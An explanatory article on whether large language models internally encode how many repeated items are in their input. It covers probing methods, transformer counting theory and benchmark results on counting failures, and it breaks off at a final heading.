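# Whether large language models internally represent the number of repeated items in their context, and how such counts are probed

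## What an internal count is, and how one looks for it

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one small piece at a time. When asked how many times a word occurs in a list, they often give the wrong number, even though every occurrence is in the input. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether the right number is present in a model's internal activity before it gives the wrong answer. Most of this work dates from late 2025 and 2026 and uses open-weight models, because anyone can record their internal values.

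In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one of Meta's smaller open-weight models, a prompt that contained the word "apple" ten times in a row and asked for the number of apples as an integer only. The model answered 8 on all ten runs. Venkatesh then fitted a probe, a linear formula that estimates the length of such a list from the model's internal values. Across lists of three to fifteen items, the estimates from the middle layers were off by 0.09 to 0.25 on average. Errors of that size normally disappear on rounding, so we would expect the probe to give 10 for the prompt that the model answers with 8.

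### The parts of a transformer

Llama, like almost all current language models, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Venkatesh checked that the ten apples become exactly ten tokens in all five models he tested, so the model isn't miscounting because words were split. The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (sixteen in Llama-3.2-1B).

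Each layer adds to each vector twice. First, the attention step adds a weighted mixture of information from the same position and earlier ones. This is the only step that moves information between tokens. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then processes each position separately and adds its output. The sum at one position after a given layer is the hidden state. Researchers also call this vector the residual stream when they follow it from layer to layer.

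Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so no position before the last apple can hold the length of the whole list. The last token of the prompt is of most interest because the model computes the first token of its answer from the hidden state there, called the answer state.

The output head, also called the unembedding, comes after the last layer. After a normalisation step, it multiplies the answer state by a large matrix to produce a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If "8" has the highest score, a model that always picks the highest-scoring token writes 8. Llama has a single token for the number 10, while Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, writes it as two tokens, one for each digit, so the first token of a Qwen2.5 answer gives only the first digit.

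### Decodable, used, reported

The question of whether the model "knows" the count combines three questions. A count is decodable if an outside observer can recover it from the hidden states, given some labelled examples. The model uses the count if its later computation depends on what the observer found. The model reports the count if it writes the right number. In the ten-apples example, the count is decodable but the model writes the wrong number. The example doesn't show whether any later computation used the number that the probe found.

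Researchers have long worried that a probe can decode a property the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, calls this a main limitation because researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a good score shows that hidden states correlate with a property, but not that the property affects the model's predictions. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave models arithmetic questions, such as the sum of 5678 and 1234, and found that a probe could recover an input number from the hidden state at any token after it. Yet overwriting hidden states with those from a question about a different number hardly changed the answer, except at the digits themselves and at the last token.

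A low probe score also doesn't establish that a model lacks the information, which may be present in a form that the chosen kind of probe cannot detect. Belinkov notes that researchers have often taken low scores to mean that the information is absent or unusable.

### Two tasks, four quantities

Studies of counting mostly use one of two kinds of input. The simpler is the identical-item list, one token repeated n times, with or without a delimiter such as a comma. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, chose it because "every item adds to the total and no item records it". A model that stores a partial count along the way cannot tie it to a particular item, since all the items look alike. A similar input is a list of different words. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, put between three and fifteen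 words in brackets and asked how many there were.

The other kind of input scatters the items through a long text, so the model has to find them before it can count them. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) inserted short records ("needles") into essays by Paul Graham, each giving one city's score in a fictitious audit. For each passage, they drew cities from a list of 100, paired each with a score from 50 to 100, and placed the records at random sentence boundaries. They then adjusted the amount of essay text to give the passage an exact length, from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens in the main comparison. In one 1,000-token passage, Seoul received a score of 86 and Beijing a score of 82, so the right answer was 2.

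Four different numbers are in play in these inputs, and a probe could be responding to any of them.

| Quantity | Ten-apple list | Passage with two records |
|---|---|---|
| Running index (items met so far), at the second item | 2 | 2 |
| Total count | 10 | 2 |
| Total length | 10 tokens, without the instruction | 1,000 tokens |
| Value of a numeral in the text | none in the list | 86 and 82, among others |

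The running index equals the total count only at the last item. A probe fitted to the states at each apple or record therefore measures the index, and a probe can measure the total only from the end of the input onwards. Shan and colleagues write k for the index at an item and N for the total at the answer state.

Total length is harder to separate from the count. In a plain list the two rise together, so a probe that returns 10 for ten apples may be using the position of the last token rather than a count. The needle passages rule out the simplest form of this confound, because a passage with two records is exactly as long as one with ten.

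The value of a written numeral, unlike the other quantities, does not require the model to add anything up. Zhu and colleagues probed LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B for the values of two- to ten-digit numbers written in the question. Their results suggest that such models represent magnitudes roughly linearly. This makes a linear code for counts more plausible, but it is not evidence that a model has counted anything.

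### The linear probe

The method became prominent through work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer in image-classification networks and compared how well the classifiers did. They likened the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, since probes take readings without altering the model. Belinkov traces the first studies of this general type in language processing to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

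Alain and Bengio also point out that a deeper layer can never contain more information about the input than the layer below it, because it computes everything from that layer. The form of that information does improve with depth. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a dump of the same file in hexadecimal code. The file holds at least as much information as the photograph, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. The input text likewise determines the number of apples, so in the information-theoretic sense the number is present from the start. A successful probe shows, more specifically, that the model has gathered the number into one vector, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

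Studies of counting mostly use ridge regression for this. Let h_i be the hidden state for prompt i, at a chosen layer and position, and n_i the true count. The researcher looks for a weight vector w and a constant b that minimise

Σ_i (n_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The first part penalises wrong estimates, and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting how heavily. The second part is needed because a hidden state has thousands of coordinates and the experiments are often small. Venkatesh had thirteen prompts per model for repeated words, and Ait Hou and colleagues had 520. With more coordinates than examples, many different weight vectors can fit the training data perfectly, and most of them are useless on other data.

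For the same reason, only the score on held-out prompts matters. Venkatesh fitted the probe on twelve prompts and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this until every prompt had been tested. Ait Hou and colleagues split their prompts into five parts and tested on each part after fitting on the other four.

The estimates can be scored in several ways, which measure different things. R² is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the true counts from their mean, so a perfect probe scores 1 and one that always outputs the mean scores 0. Mean absolute error is the average size of the error in items. Rounded accuracy is the share of estimates that round to the true count. A probe can track the count well, with a high R², and still often round to the wrong integer. If the counts run evenly from 1 to 10, an R² of 0.91 leaves a root-mean-square error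 of about 0.86 items. Rounding gives the right integer only when the error is below 0.5, so such a probe may be wrong about half the time.

Even a good held-out score should be compared with a baseline. Ait Hou and colleagues shuffled the counts among their prompts and refitted the probe, and its rounded accuracy fell to about 0.07, roughly chance for thirteen possible lengths. Belinkov describes related tests by Hewitt and Liang, who found that non-linear probes can do well on randomised labels by memorising them, while linear probes mostly cannot, which is one reason to keep the probe simple. A probe may also work only at certain positions in the input. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reports near-perfect rounded counts of individual symbols in a small transformer, but with a separate probe for each of three input positions. This does not establish that a single probe would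 work at all three.

Another reason to prefer linear probes comes from *RepProbe* (2026), a benchmark of video language models that count repeated actions. It points out that the output head is itself a linear map, so a linear probe on the same final state h has no more capacity than the head. Suppose the probe's estimate is m = w·h + b. If the head gave each number k the score k·m − k²/2, the integer nearest to m would always rank above the other numbers, and that score is just a weighted sum of the coordinates of h plus a constant. The architecture therefore allows a linearly readable count in the last layer to reach the answer, but the head's actual weights may not work this way. Ait Hou and colleagues say explicitly that a high probe score does not show that the head uses the probe's direction.

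### Other readings, and interventions

Nearest-centroid classification, an alternative to the ridge probe, averages the training states for each count and assigns each new state to the closest average. The averages need not lie on a straight line, but the states for different counts must be reasonably separate. In Qwen3-8B, Shan and colleagues estimated the running index of a needle with an R² of 0.91, but nearest-centroid classification at the same layer was right for only 46% of held-out states. The states broadly follow the index, but those of neighbouring indices overlap.

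The logit lens, which Venkatesh credits to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, applies the model's own final normalisation and output head to a hidden state from an earlier layer, so it needs no fitting. The top-scoring token indicates what the model would write if the computation stopped there. Early layers may not use the format that the output head requires, so failing to find a count with the lens is weak evidence that the count is absent. In the ten-apple case, the lens gave no numbers through layer 12, although the probe had worked since layer 1.

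To find out whether the model uses a count, a researcher has to intervene in its computation and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching does this by replacing internal values with values from a second run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites a chosen value with the stored one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the patched value carried information about the landmark. For counting, the researcher could use one prompt with seven apples and another with ten, and check whether patching shifts the answer towards the number in the stored run.

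Patching values from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether the behaviour needs them. A patch carries over every difference between the two prompts, which in a plain list includes the length as well as the count. Ablation is a cruder, related method that replaces a value with zeros or with its average.

Steering is a narrower intervention, in which the researcher adds a multiple of one direction to the hidden state, h′ = h + αd. Here d is usually the probe's weight vector w scaled to length one. The probe's estimate then rises by α‖w‖, so setting α = 3/‖w‖ raises it by three. If the model uses that direction as its count, its answer should also rise by three. Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B on addition problems and obtained a larger answer in up to 73% of cases. They counted any increase as a success,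 which is a looser test than requiring an increase of the intended size.

Patching and steering can give different results for the same state. In six open-weight models, Dai and Fan steered the state at the final prompt token along the fitted count direction, and the answer stayed the same at essentially every site they tried. When they patched in the entire final-layer state from another prompt, the models produced the first token of that prompt's answer, even after the count coordinate was restored to its value before the patch.

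## What theory says about counting in a transformer

A transformer has to gather a count through attention, because no other step moves information between tokens. This is awkward because attention computes averages, and an average doesn't grow with the number of items in it.

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given position, a head computes a score s_j for every position j it can see, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, and outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors v_j:

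α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i), output = Σ_j α_j v_j.

The softmax weights in an attention head always sum to one. If the input is k apples with equal scores and the same value vector v, each apple gets the weight 1/k and the output is k · (1/k) · v = v, so three apples and three hundred apples give the same output. The output is also v when the scores are unequal, because the weights still sum to one.

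Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, worked out what happens with two kinds of token. Their result assumes a transformer that has no information about position and no causal mask, the rule that stops a position from attending to later ones. If the input holds n₀ zeros and n₁ ones, all the zeros share one state after the first layer and all the ones share another, and both states depend only on the ratio n₀/n₁. The same holds at every later layer. Such a model cannot tell 10 from 1100, although the second string has twice as many ones. It can still compute proportions, as Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*

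Real language models have a causal mask and positional information, but these don't always remove the problem. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained small transformers to write the running count at each position of a list of up to 50 identical letters. Two- and four-layer models without positional embeddings scored 2% even on the lengths they had trained on, the same as a model that gives one constant answer at all 50 positions. Models with rotary embeddings, the type that Llama and Qwen use, also scored 2%. Rotary embeddings change the attention scores but not the value vectors, so the head still averages identical vectors.

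### One token that occurs exactly once

Many language models place a special start token before every input, and a head can use it to recover the number of targets. Suppose the head gives equal scores to the start token and to k targets, and negligible weight to everything else. The start token then gets the weight 1/(k+1). If its value vector has a 1 in some coordinate where the targets have a 0, that coordinate of the output equals 1/(k+1). The head still measures only the ratio of start tokens to targets, but this identifies k because there is always exactly one start token.

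With a causal mask, the same head also produces the running index. At the third apple it attends to three targets and outputs 1/4, and at the tenth it outputs 1/11.

The weights for neighbouring counts get closer together as the count grows. Going from 3 targets to 4 lowers the weight from 0.25 to 0.20, while going from 50 to 51 lowers it only from 0.0196 to 0.0192. In general, the gap between the weights for k and k+1 targets is 1/((k+1)(k+2)), so it shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the count.

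Computers store such weights with limited precision. Open-weight models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 1/256 and 1/128, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/32,768 apart. The weights for successive counts become closer together than that at k = 180, and the first two counts whose weights round to the same number are 189 and 190. Around k = 500, about four successive counts share each rounded weight.

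This example is idealised, so models won't necessarily fail at 190. If the model adds the weight to a coordinate that already holds 1, the available numbers are 1/128 apart, and counts as low as 13 and 14 round to the same value. But a model can also write the weight into many coordinates at different scales. Their rounding boundaries then fall in different places, so the whole vector can distinguish more counts than any single coordinate can.

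### Representational collapse

Barbero and colleagues proved a more general version of this crowding, which they call representational collapse. They compared a sequence of n tokens with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. As n grows, the final hidden states of the two sequences become arbitrarily close.

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. The extra token's share of attention tends to zero and the other weights barely change, so the attention output barely changes either. Both sequences end in the same token, so the layer adds this output to the same vector in both cases. The two states therefore enter the next layer almost equal, and the argument repeats. At any finite precision, the model must miscount at least one of the two sequences at some length.

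The theorem requires that token vectors and attention scores stay bounded and that the effect of positional information decays to zero with distance. Some positional schemes that violate the second assumption might avoid the collapse. For example, Barbero and colleagues show that if the scores alternate between 1 and 0 along one sequence and between 0 and 1 along the other, the two attention patterns remain different however long the input is. The theorem also covers only sequences that end in the repeated token, whereas a prompt may continue with a question after the list.

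The theorem doesn't give the length at which states merge, so the group measured it in Gemma 7B, Google's open-weight model. They asked the model how many ones were in a string of ones and compared the last-layer states for strings that differed by a single digit. The difference approached machine precision at around 50 digits. With random digits, the states also drew closer, but more slowly. In a separate copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. These measurements come from the last layer, so they do not show whether the strings were easier to tell apart earlier in the network.

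### Telling the targets from other tokens

If a list contains only identical items, the model can count all of them, but in most other inputs it has to count some tokens and ignore the rest. Yehudai and colleagues studied this with a task in which the model must return how often the last token occurs in the sequence. For the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", the answer is 4.

Their simplest construction gives every word of the vocabulary its own direction, at right angles to all the others. This requires the hidden dimension d to be at least the vocabulary size m. A head that attends equally to all positions then produces a histogram. In the example, the entries for a, b, c and d are proportional to 4, 2, 2 and 1, and an MLP block of width d picks out the entry for the last token. A softmax head outputs these numbers divided by the sequence length, here 9, so the model also needs the length to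 turn a share into a count.

When the vocabulary size m is larger than the dimension d, some token vectors must overlap, so copies of one token can change the count of another. If m is at least 2d, some pair of unit-length token vectors overlaps by at least 1/√(2d − 1). Llama-3.2-1B has a dimension of 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so this minimum is about 0.016. With that overlap, 32 copies of the wrong token would shift the histogram construction's estimate by half an item, enough to make it round to the wrong number. This is a worst case, and most pairs of tokens may overlap less.

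Their alternative, CountAttend, works with overlapping vectors. The last token attends only to tokens identical to itself, so each of the c copies gets the weight 1/c. A positional marker on the last token makes its own weight readable, so it serves the same purpose as the start token above. With n tokens in the input, the gap between the scores of matching tokens and those of other tokens must grow at least with log(2n), which is about 10 for a passage of 10,000 tokens. Otherwise, the combined weight of the irrelevant text distorts the result. Rounding can help. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) analyses a formal model of attention at finite precision in which, on long enough inputs, the weights of all but the top-scoring tokens round to zero and the head computes an exact average over the top-scoring ones.

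CountAttend leaves the model with 1/c, and Yehudai and colleagues require it to output c as a single number. They prove that an MLP block with one hidden layer needs a width proportional to n to invert 1/c accurately enough, so a model of fixed size must fail on long inputs. This width requirement depends on the form of the answer. When numbers are single tokens, a language model only has to give the right one the highest score. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, show that a linear output layer can do this from one number if that number differs for each count. The model then doesn't need to invert 1/c, but it still has to keep the values for neighbouring counts distinguishable.

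Yehudai and colleagues also derive a bound for transformers of any depth. Among m token vectors with d coordinates and length at most R, two must lie within 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1) of each other, and a network whose output changes only gradually with its input cannot give these two tokens very different counts. This distance bound is of little use for realistic models, because any two such vectors are at most 2R apart anyway. The formula gives a smaller distance only when m exceeds 2^d, which for a vocabulary of 128,000 requires d to be at most 16. At realistic sizes, the argument still shows that the network's sensitivity to its input must grow with the length of the list.

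The group's experiments support a gradual version of the dimension argument. They trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on vocabularies of up to 512 tokens. The error rose steadily with vocabulary size until it reached the level of random guessing, which happened at larger vocabularies for models with more dimensions. They also tested four pretrained models of two to four billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, on arrays of 5 to 30 numbers. Errors grew with array length in all four, though much less in Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 Mini. But these arrays contained at most eight different numbers, and every model has room for eight separate directions, so the threshold at d = m does not obviously explain the errors.

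### Two strategies in trained models

Behrens and colleagues studied which counting solutions small transformers learn. Their one-layer models received lists of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32 and had to output how often the token at each position occurred in the list. The models had no positional information and no causal mask.

In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens with one another and writes the result along a single direction, so the MLP block needs only one hidden neuron. In inventory-based counting, attention only mixes the tokens, and the MLP block has one hidden neuron for each token in the alphabet, so this strategy needs far more parameters.

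The available strategies depend on the softmax. Without it, attention summed instead of averaging, and a single neuron was enough. With the softmax and no start token, the models came close to full accuracy only when both the dimension and the number of neurons exceeded the size of the alphabet. That solution also benefits from the fixed length of the lists, since 30% of ten tokens is always three. Adding a start token made the single-neuron strategy possible even with the softmax.

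One trained model with a start token, 45 dimensions and two hidden neurons reached 99.9% accuracy. Its attention weight on the start token varied with how often the current token occurred. When the researchers fed the MLP block artificial mixtures with more or less of the start token's vector, the predicted count changed accordingly. Unlike the textbook construction, the model gave less attention to matching tokens than to different ones. A trained network can therefore use the start token to count without giving it a weight of exactly 1/(k+1).

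### Counting beyond the trained lengths

A transformer has little room to count as a person does, by adding one for each item. A token can use an earlier token's result only in the next layer, so a model with sixteen layers can chain roughly sixteen steps. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) concludes that a transformer can count by iteration only up to about its number of layers, or a fixed multiple of it. For longer lists, each position has to compute its count in parallel from everything before it. A running index in the hidden states is therefore no evidence that the model passes a counter from item to item.

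Whether a parallel solution extends to new lengths seems to depend on how the model represents position. Chang and Bisk trained models on counts up to 50 and tested them on counts from 51 to 100. They shifted the position numbers at random during training so that the models would also see late positions. On the plain list, two-layer models with sinusoidal, learned or scalar position embeddings scored 100% within the trained range and 0% beyond it.

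The results changed when each sequence began with a number to count on from, and the training data included a second letter that appeared up to 100 times. Two-layer models with sinusoidal positional embeddings or none at all now scored 100% on the larger counts. Those with rotary embeddings scored 79%, and those with scalar embeddings 18%. The opening number may have helped because it differed from the other tokens, as a start token does. But these models had already seen up to 100 copies of the second letter in training, so they only had to transfer the skill from one letter to another.

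In the harder versions without that help, Chang and Bisk's transformers succeeded only with four layers, and different forms of counting required different embeddings. Older recurrent networks, which update a stored state after every token, passed all the tests. The transformer scores are the best of five training runs, so they show what these models can achieve rather than what training usually produces.

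### What a probe should find

The hidden states may still contain the count, because a single attention layer can write a signal that identifies it. A probe may therefore succeed very early in the network. Expressive power is not the obstacle either. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can test any condition on token counts that combines polynomial inequalities, such as whether the square of one count exceeds another.

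However, the signals for large counts should lie closer together, and Shan and colleagues report this crowding in two language models. Crowding affects the choice of probe. If the only signal were the idealised coordinate 1/(k+1), the best linear estimate for lists of 3 to 15 items would be off by 1.2 items on average and would round to the right number for only three of the thirteen lengths, while a nearest-centroid classifier would get all thirteen right. Venkatesh's linear probes were off by only 0.09 to 0.25 over the same range, so the states he recorded must encode the count more linearly than this coordinate does. Later computation may have made the code more linear, several heads may have contributed curves that combine into a line, or the probe may have read the position of the last token.

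Precision must eventually limit any such code, but the theorems don't establish at what length this happens in a given model, or whether training finds a code anywhere near as good as the constructed ones. Dai and Fan measured limits that differ widely between models, and they state that no theoretical result predicts or rules out counting at any particular length.

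## How models fail when they are asked to count

To find these limits, Dai and Fan gave 205 language models lists of identical items, normally the letter "a" separated by commas. They started with one item, added one at a time, and scored an answer as right only if the count was exact.

### Counting capacity

The length of the first wrong answer would be a poor measure of the limit. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model gave at least one right answer beyond its first mistake, so the first mistake is usually an isolated slip. Dai and Fan instead fitted two success rates to the whole record, p₁ for lists of up to τ items and p₂ for longer ones, with p₁ above one half and p₂ below it. If a model was right on c₁ of the first τ lists and on c₂ of the remaining n − τ, the log-likelihood of that cut is

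ℓ(τ) = c₁ ln p₁ + (τ − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − τ − c₂) ln(1 − p₂),

where p₁ = c₁/τ and p₂ = c₂/(n − τ). The counting capacity is the τ with the highest value, provided that the two rates beat a single rate by more than ln n.

Suppose a model is right on 38 of the first 40 lists and on 2 of the next 20. A cut at 40 gives rates of 0.95 and 0.10 and a log-likelihood of −14.4, while a single rate of 0.67 gives −38.2. The difference of 23.8 is far above ln 60 (about 4.1), so the capacity is 40 unless another cut fits better. The one-half rule prevents a small drop, say from 100% to 95%, from counting as the limit.

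Among the measurements that ended in wrong answers, the median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on. Llama-3.2-1B, the model that answered 8 for ten apples, had a capacity of 2. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 (only four of them) to 56 for those from 2026. Over the same period, the median context window, the amount of text a model can take in, grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Newer models aren't always better, though, as Claude Opus 4.6 counted to about 620 and Opus 4.7 only to about 157.

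The collapse is sudden. When Dai and Fan rescanned ten models five times each around the limit, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% within 26 items, about a tenth of the capacity. In the first version of the study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), they took this suddenness as evidence that models use up a finite set of internal states, "analogous to counting on fingers". They are more cautious in the revised version, noting that the two-rate fit cannot itself show how abrupt a collapse is. Single scans of one model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small differences in capacity between models mean little.

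### Answers that are off by a round number

Beyond the limit, many wrong answers miss the true count by a fixed amount. Most of these are off by one to five items, but errors near 50 or 100 also become common on lists of more than about a hundred items. Other answers are round numbers that the model gives for many different list lengths.

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the hundred-item error most clearly. In one scan, 32 of its 47 wrong answers past the limit were exactly 100 too low. To test whether this was a slip in writing out a three-digit number, Dai and Fan asked for the answer in English words and as separate digits. The error persisted in 31 of 62 wrong answers with words and 42 of 58 with separate digits. When they asked only for the last digit, the model was right on 233 of 240 lists of up to 479 items, well past its capacity of about 350.

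The model had therefore tracked the length precisely enough to get the last digit right, even when its answer was 100 too low. But Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, using about 1,800 tokens per list, and it may have dropped the hundred in that text. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller Google model that answered immediately in this test, most often made a similar error of ten, which accounted for 11 of its 49 wrong answers with digits and 14 of 42 with words.

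### The same count with other symbols

How far a model can count can vary with the symbols used, whereas a counter that worked on abstract items would do equally well with any symbol. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Llama 4 Maverick had a capacity of 55 for "a" and 5 for "aa".

Dai and Fan tested 16 models with eleven combinations of symbol and delimiter. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between symbols and delimiters for 6%. The rest was noise or effects specific to one model. The models therefore ranked in roughly the same order whatever they counted. The models' share of the variance was so large partly because their median capacities ranged widely, from 12 to 295. Among six open-weight models with more similar capacities, differences between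 models accounted for 39% of the variance, and symbols and delimiters for 30%.

The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within a model. How the models count depends on the particular symbols, not just on how many tokens they take up.

### Lists of different words

Models can fail at much shorter lengths when the items are different words. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts, 20 for each list length from 3 to 15 and each of five kinds of item: common English words, rare English words, nouns from one other language, nouns from several languages, and random strings of letters and digits. Llama 3.1 70B, which had a capacity of 16 in Dai and Fan's test, got none of the 20 lists of eleven common words right, although Ait Hou and colleagues used a compressed 4-bit version.

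The models made different mistakes on the same lists. In the table, the even–odd gap is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, in percentage points. The third column covers common words only.

| Model | Even–odd gap | Wrong answers that were too low | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +40 | 46% | 70% | 92% |
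| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | +39 | 92% | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +36 | 75% | 58% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 | 94% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +10 | 11% | 86% | 93% |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 | 95% | 30% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 | 99% | 43% | 54% |

Qwen 2.5 32B counted all 20 lists of ten common words correctly but only one of the 20 lists of eleven, usually answering 12. It never counted fifteen words correctly and tended to answer 14. Gemma 2 27B also often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. Llama almost always answered too low. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also answered too low, but its wrong answers were concentrated on a few mid-range numbers, and a quarter of them were 11.

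Such habits can make a model seem better at counting lists of certain lengths than it is. Gemma 2 9B, a smaller version of the 27B model, gave the same mid-range number for most of the longer lists, so it was right whenever a list had that length. Accuracy at a single length is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of wrong answers.

These error patterns also change during training. Qwen 2.5 32B's even–odd gap on common words grew from 47 points before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, to 77 points afterwards. OLMo's errors initially clustered at 4, 5 and 6, then moved to larger numbers later in training. Ait Hou and colleagues did not find an explanation in how often each number occurs in OLMo's training data.

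### More tokens, fewer errors

At fifteen items, all seven models counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the random strings took up about four times as many tokens. Ait Hou and colleagues built the random strings to test a common explanation for counting errors, which is that tokenization splits items into pieces and makes it harder for the model to identify what it should count.

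This rules out the simple version of the explanation, in which more tokens per item always make counting harder. Splitting could still make counting harder in some cases, since random strings are also easier to tell apart than common words, and this may have outweighed any harm.

The researchers also tested whether Qwen 2.5 32B counts space-separated chunks instead of items, by including one two-word item such as "new york" in each list. On lists with an even number of items, it gave the number of items 65 to 78% of the time and the number of chunks at most 12.5% of the time. Lists with an odd number of items are less informative because their number of chunks is even, and the model tends to give even answers anyway. With eleven items, for example, it answered 12 in 85% of cases.

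Prompt length didn't explain the errors either. Placing about 760 tokens of filler before the list lowered the same model's accuracy from 100% to 90% on five words, and from 5% to 0% on thirteen. Both drops are small compared with the drop from five words to thirteen. Other models may be more sensitive to earlier text, which roughly halved the capacity of Qwen 3.6 35B in Dai and Fan's tests.

### Records scattered through a passage

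Shan and colleagues asked twelve models or pairs of related models to count the audit records in passages that contained between 1 and 20. Without reasoning, median accuracy fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty, even in passages of only 1,000 tokens.

Counting seems to get harder for models when they also have to pick out the items to count. Many of today's models can easily count twenty identical letters, so the size of the number is not the main obstacle. Dai and Fan tested six open-weight models on sequences that mixed the target item with other items. The models were right only 10 to 48% of the time, at counts they handled reliably in plain lists.

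Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, averaged over all record counts and passage lengths up to 20,000 tokens. With five records, Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy rose from 37% to 100% in 1,000-token passages, but only from 33% to 43% in 20,000-token passages.

Shan and colleagues suggest a reason why reasoning still fails in long passages. A reasoning model usually lists the records one by one. If it misses each record with probability γ, independently of the others, it finds all N of them with probability (1 − γ)^N. A miss rate of 2% gives 90% accuracy with five records but only 67% with twenty. If the miss rate rises with passage length, accuracy falls most when there are many records. Shan and colleagues present this as a heuristic, and real errors need not be independent.

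### Why reasoning helps with records but not with identical items

Reasoning had no such effect when the items were identical. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. For the middle half of the models, the change ranged from a loss of 3 items to a gain of 7.

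Reasoning changed some models' capacity a lot. Some DeepSeek models had a capacity of 10 to 15 items without reasoning and at least 70 with it. In 16 of the 77 pairs, the reasoning version ran out of output allowance before it clearly failed, so its capacity may have been higher than measured. Dai and Fan repeated these 16 scans with four times the allowance. The median change across all 77 pairs rose only from zero to one item, although ten of the repeated scans still did not establish a limit.

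The ranges tested explain part of the contrast with the scattered records. Shan and colleagues tested up to twenty records, where models without reasoning mostly failed and had much room to improve. On identical items, most models were still accurate at twenty, so reasoning could help only on longer lists. But the ranges can't explain all of the contrast, because reasoning helped Gemma 4 26B on one task and hurt it on the other. With five records in 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised its accuracy from 43% to 93%. On identical items, it had a capacity of 83 without reasoning (two other scans gave 46 and 75), but with reasoning it began to run out of tokens at 41 items, even with the larger allowance.

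Dai and Fan's explanation is that a model has nothing to mark its place among identical items. After writing "Seoul, Beijing", it can look in the passage for a record that is not yet on its list, but after writing "37", it can't find the thirty-seventh "a" without counting up to it again.

Some models can follow many more steps than they can count items when each step has a recognisable place in the text. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of 89, followed chains of about 300 links, in which each word points to the next, and kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions. Two other models did similarly well, so the length of a sequence does not by itself explain the counting failures. In a task where objects swap places, reasoning raised the number of swaps that 13 models could follow by a median factor of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for their counting capacity.

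The models' written reasoning also fits the explanation. Dai and Fan classified 697 traces that led to wrong answers, with help from a language model. In 125 of them, the model wrote out a count that stopped at a round number, and in 96 it counted past the end of the list. One would expect both errors from a model that cannot tell where it is in the list. In 140 others, the model kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens. However, some developers show only a summary of the reasoning, and in 434 of the 697 traces the final answer did not follow from the visible text.

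The copying test is harder to reconcile with the explanation. When told to copy the list exactly, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded up to 448 items, five times its counting capacity. Dai and Fan argue that copying provides a landmark at every step, since the model can check each new token against the original. But the items are equally alike in both tasks, so it isn't obvious how the model would find its place in the original.

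None of these experiments isolates the effect of whether the items can be told apart, because the control tasks differ from counting in other ways and the scattered records also require a search. Ait Hou and colleagues come closest to a direct test. When they told Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo to write out the items in a list of 10 to 15 different words before giving the number, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. They did not repeat this with identical words. R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, which reasons by default, had nearly the same even–odd gap as Qwen 2.5 32B, so distinct items and written reasoning are not enough to remove the gap. It may matter whether the model lists the items.

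### Missing or unreported

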